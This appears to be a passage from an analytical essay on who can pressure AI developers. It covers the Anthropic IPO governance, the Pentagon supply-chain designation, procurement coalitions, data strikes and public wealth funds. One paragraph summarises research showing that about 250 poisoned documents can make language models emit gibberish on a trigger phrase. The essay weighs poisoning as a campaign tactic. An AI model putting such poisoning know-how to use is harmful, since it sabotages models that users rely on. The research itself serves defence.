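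Larger investors have leverage through financing contracts rather than votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic without ordinary votes, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but suppliers have contracts that govern when the company can draw on their financing. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner notes that having such rights doesn't prove a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a developer that gives up a profitable practice would find it harder to meet a revenue target.

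### Trustees in place of shareholders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect Anthropic's public mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so w is zero for them in the inequality above, and even slight concern for others should decide their vote. The chair runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

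The public, however, can't choose or remove the trustees, who appoint their own successors. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so they act mainly by choosing directors. The trust can also block important decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the trust's governing terms. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outsiders can't tell how far the trust could resist them.

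Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those of shareholders. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires it to report on this periodically. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) says the company's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty, and in a listed company this large, those suing must together own at least $2 million of shares. It would take about 2,000 people who each bought $1,000 of stock in the offering to reach that threshold.

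OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Stokel-Walker traces these powers to an agreement with California's attorney general, reached when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Because the company needed his consent, an elected official secured powers for the foundation that neither customers nor small shareholders could have obtained. These powers may be weaker in practice, since many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

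### The Pentagon as a customer

Large customers can also set terms, but the best-documented attempt pressed a developer to loosen its restrictions. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned it under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Governments normally use such measures against suppliers they suspect of sabotage or spying.

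A Pentagon supply-chain designation can hurt a developer more than a cancelled contract because it can also stop the Pentagon's contractors from using the developer's product in their defence work. A household that cancels its subscription has no such power over other customers. If the Pentagon spent $200 million a year on a developer's models and its contractors spent another $1 billion on them for defence work, a designation would put $1.2 billion a year at risk, six times as much as cancelling the Pentagon's own contract.

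Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that one was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

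Anthropic went to court rather than accept the terms. It was able to do so because its other business was growing fast and many customers rewarded it for refusing. The Pentagon was also able to sustain the dispute, because OpenAI, Google and others were willing to supply it. The designation therefore did not get a concession from Anthropic, but it showed every other developer the possible consequences of refusing.

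All taxpayers, including the lower 80%, fund the Pentagon's purchases, and an elected administration decides how to use those purchases. Its supporters can argue that this is how the public should set terms for AI. But an election covers hundreds of issues at once, and nobody voted specifically on whether developers may refuse to help with surveillance. The people boycotting OpenAI that same week wanted the limits that their government was punishing a developer for setting.

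### Purchasing rules with public aims

Other public buyers have used contracts to protect people with little money of their own. In 2009 the clothing company Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras soon after its workers unionised. Under pressure from students, close to 100 American universities ended or suspended agreements that let Russell put their names on its clothes. Within a year Russell agreed to open a new factory and rehire the 1,200 workers, who could not have boycotted the company effectively themselves.

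Universities could try the same with AI. If 200 of them each had a contract worth $1 million a year, they could together threaten to withdraw $200 million a year. Coordinating 200 purchasing offices is much easier than coordinating the 833,000 subscribers it would take to match that sum. San José started a coalition of American public agencies that does part of this work by providing standard contract terms and a form on which suppliers describe how their AI systems work.

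These rules usually concern the product the buyer receives. A university can easily forbid a developer to train on students' essays, and can check some of what it receives. Making the contract depend on the developer's military work is harder, because the university would have to give up a useful product over something that happens elsewhere.

The law also limits how American states can use their purchasing power. In 1996 Massachusetts began penalising companies that did business with Burma's military government when they bid for state contracts, and Apple and other companies withdrew from the country. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law in 2000 because it interfered with federal foreign policy. A state that refused to buy from developers because they supplied the Pentagon could expect a similar challenge.

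Pension funds mostly buy shares, so their rules depend on voting or refusing to invest. Votes achieve little at Anthropic. If the funds refuse to invest, others can buy the shares at a slightly lower price, as in Broccardo and colleagues' model. Public purchasing would also weaken if wages and taxes fell. It would weaken more slowly than household subscriptions, because institutions can keep buying for years after their students or residents become poorer.

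### Withholding data

People who pay nothing still give developers conversations, posts and photographs. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people can use their data to put pressure on developers. In a data strike, they stop providing data or delete what they have provided. In data poisoning, they provide misleading data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a rival. *Data Leverage* compares these methods by how hard they are to carry out, what legal and ethical problems they raise, and how much they could achieve.

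Helping a rival seems more promising than a strike. Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated users giving their data to a small competitor in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* In some cases, when 20% of users did so, the competitor got 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance. The systems tested, which included a film recommender, were much simpler than today's chatbots.

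The mathematics of language models points the same way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated that the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is proportional to D^(−0.28), where D is the amount of training text. Each extra page therefore helps less than the one before:

| Amount of data | Data-related error, compared with a developer that has all of it |
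|---|---|
| 99% (1% withheld) | 0.3% higher |
| 80% (20% withheld) | 6% higher |
| 50% (half withheld) | 21% higher |
| 20% (a small rival after contributions) | 57% higher |
| 1% (the same rival before them) | 3.6 times as high |

A strike by a fifth of all contributors barely hurts the large developer, while the same people could bring a weak rival much closer to it. The formula treats all text as equally useful, so it understates what a strike by rare experts could do. But it also assumes the data disappears, whereas a developer that has copies loses only future contributions.

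Poisoning takes far less data. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. But poisoning is a poor bargaining tool, because campaigners who announce their demands also warn the developer to filter its data, and users are the people most exposed to a sabotaged model.

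Website owners have already tried withholding their content from AI developers on a large scale. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that owners had fully barred AI crawlers from more than 28% of the most important sources in a widely used collection of web text, mostly within a year. The paper did not measure how these restrictions affected models, and a crawler can ignore them. Some owners have sold access instead. Reddit reportedly gets about $60 million a year from Google, although its users wrote the posts.

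Authors got more through the courts. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, for downloading pirated books. It paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026, according to Allmind. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement compensates authors but gives them no power to refuse such training.

Data strikes would partly suit the lower 80%, because a free user's conversations may be as useful for training a model as a subscriber's, and opting out is free. However, there is no good evidence that an organised data strike has changed a frontier developer's conduct. If developers rely more on AI-generated text or paid specialists, ordinary users' data will be worth less to them.

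### Income from AI without control over it

Governments could give everyone a share of what developers earn instead of finding new ways to put pressure on them. A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens and may pay each of them a yearly dividend. The dividend would replace some lost wages, but people would gain a say in what developers do only if the fund's shares carried enough votes to influence decisions.

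Anthropic has set up something that looks similar. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that can support charities or advance the company's mission in other ways. At the offer price, these shares were worth about $70 billion. Split equally among Americans, that would be a little over $200 each. If the fund could spend 4% of its value a year, that would come to about $8 each. The shares are Class N, which have no ordinary votes.

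A dividend that replaced wages would need a much larger fund. To pay $10,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults at the same 4%, the fund would need $66 trillion, or 44 times Anthropic's expected value of $1.5 trillion before its listing. If AI raised returns to 10%, the fund could be 60% smaller.

Payments like these would restore some consumer leverage, since people could spend the money or withhold it. In the earlier calculation, the revenue that a boycott by the lower 80% put at risk fell from $279 million to $123 million. Restoring that group's old share of household spending would raise the figure to $186 million, reversing about two-fifths of the fall. The rest of the fall came from developers selling more to businesses, which a dividend for households wouldn't change.

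Voting shares don't guarantee control either. If a public fund had bought every share in Anthropic's offering for $93.5 billion, the founders could still have outvoted it. Norway's wealth fund, one of the world's largest, owned about 1% of Tesla when it opposed a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved it in November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes.

### Whether payments would make people dependent

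People who live on payments from AI companies might hesitate to challenge them. How serious this is depends largely on who can stop the money:

| Source of the money | Who can stop it | What say it gives people over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary payments by a developer | The developer | None |
| A tax on developers, paid out equally | The legislature | None beyond their existing votes |
| A public fund with non-voting shares | The legislature | None |
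| A public fund with voting shares | The legislature | A say through the fund, unless founders keep a majority |
| Shares that each person owns | Nobody, short of confiscation, but people can sell them | One small vote each, with the same exception |

Even when a developer can't stop the payments, its profits may determine their size. Suppose everyone receives $10,000 a year, all of it from AI companies' profits. A boycott that cuts those profits by 1% costs each person $100 whether or not they join, so the dividend gives an individual almost no extra reason to stay out. The dividend would matter more in voting, because a safety law that cuts profits by a fifth would cost every voter $2,000, and its opponents would tell them so. If the fund invested in the whole economy and AI developers supplied only a tenth of its income, the same law would cost each voter $200.

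Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend hasn't made Alaskans consistently side with the oil companies. The legislature raised oil taxes sharply in 2007, and in 2014 voters narrowly kept a law that had cut them. But Alaska is only a partial test, because the fund invests around the world, so dividends don't fall immediately when oil companies earn less, and because few Alaskans live on them.

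Alaskans turned out to depend more on politicians. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker faced a budget deficit and cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature must approve the money each year, so nobody is entitled to it. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full payments, but the state has since mostly paid less than the old formula required.

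Giving people shares outright would protect them from annual budget decisions, but they might sell the shares. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares. Many people were short of money and sold theirs cheaply, and ownership soon became highly concentrated. Families who had just lost their wages to AI would face the same pressure to sell. A rule against selling would keep ownership spread out, but it would also stop families from selling shares to pay for an emergency.
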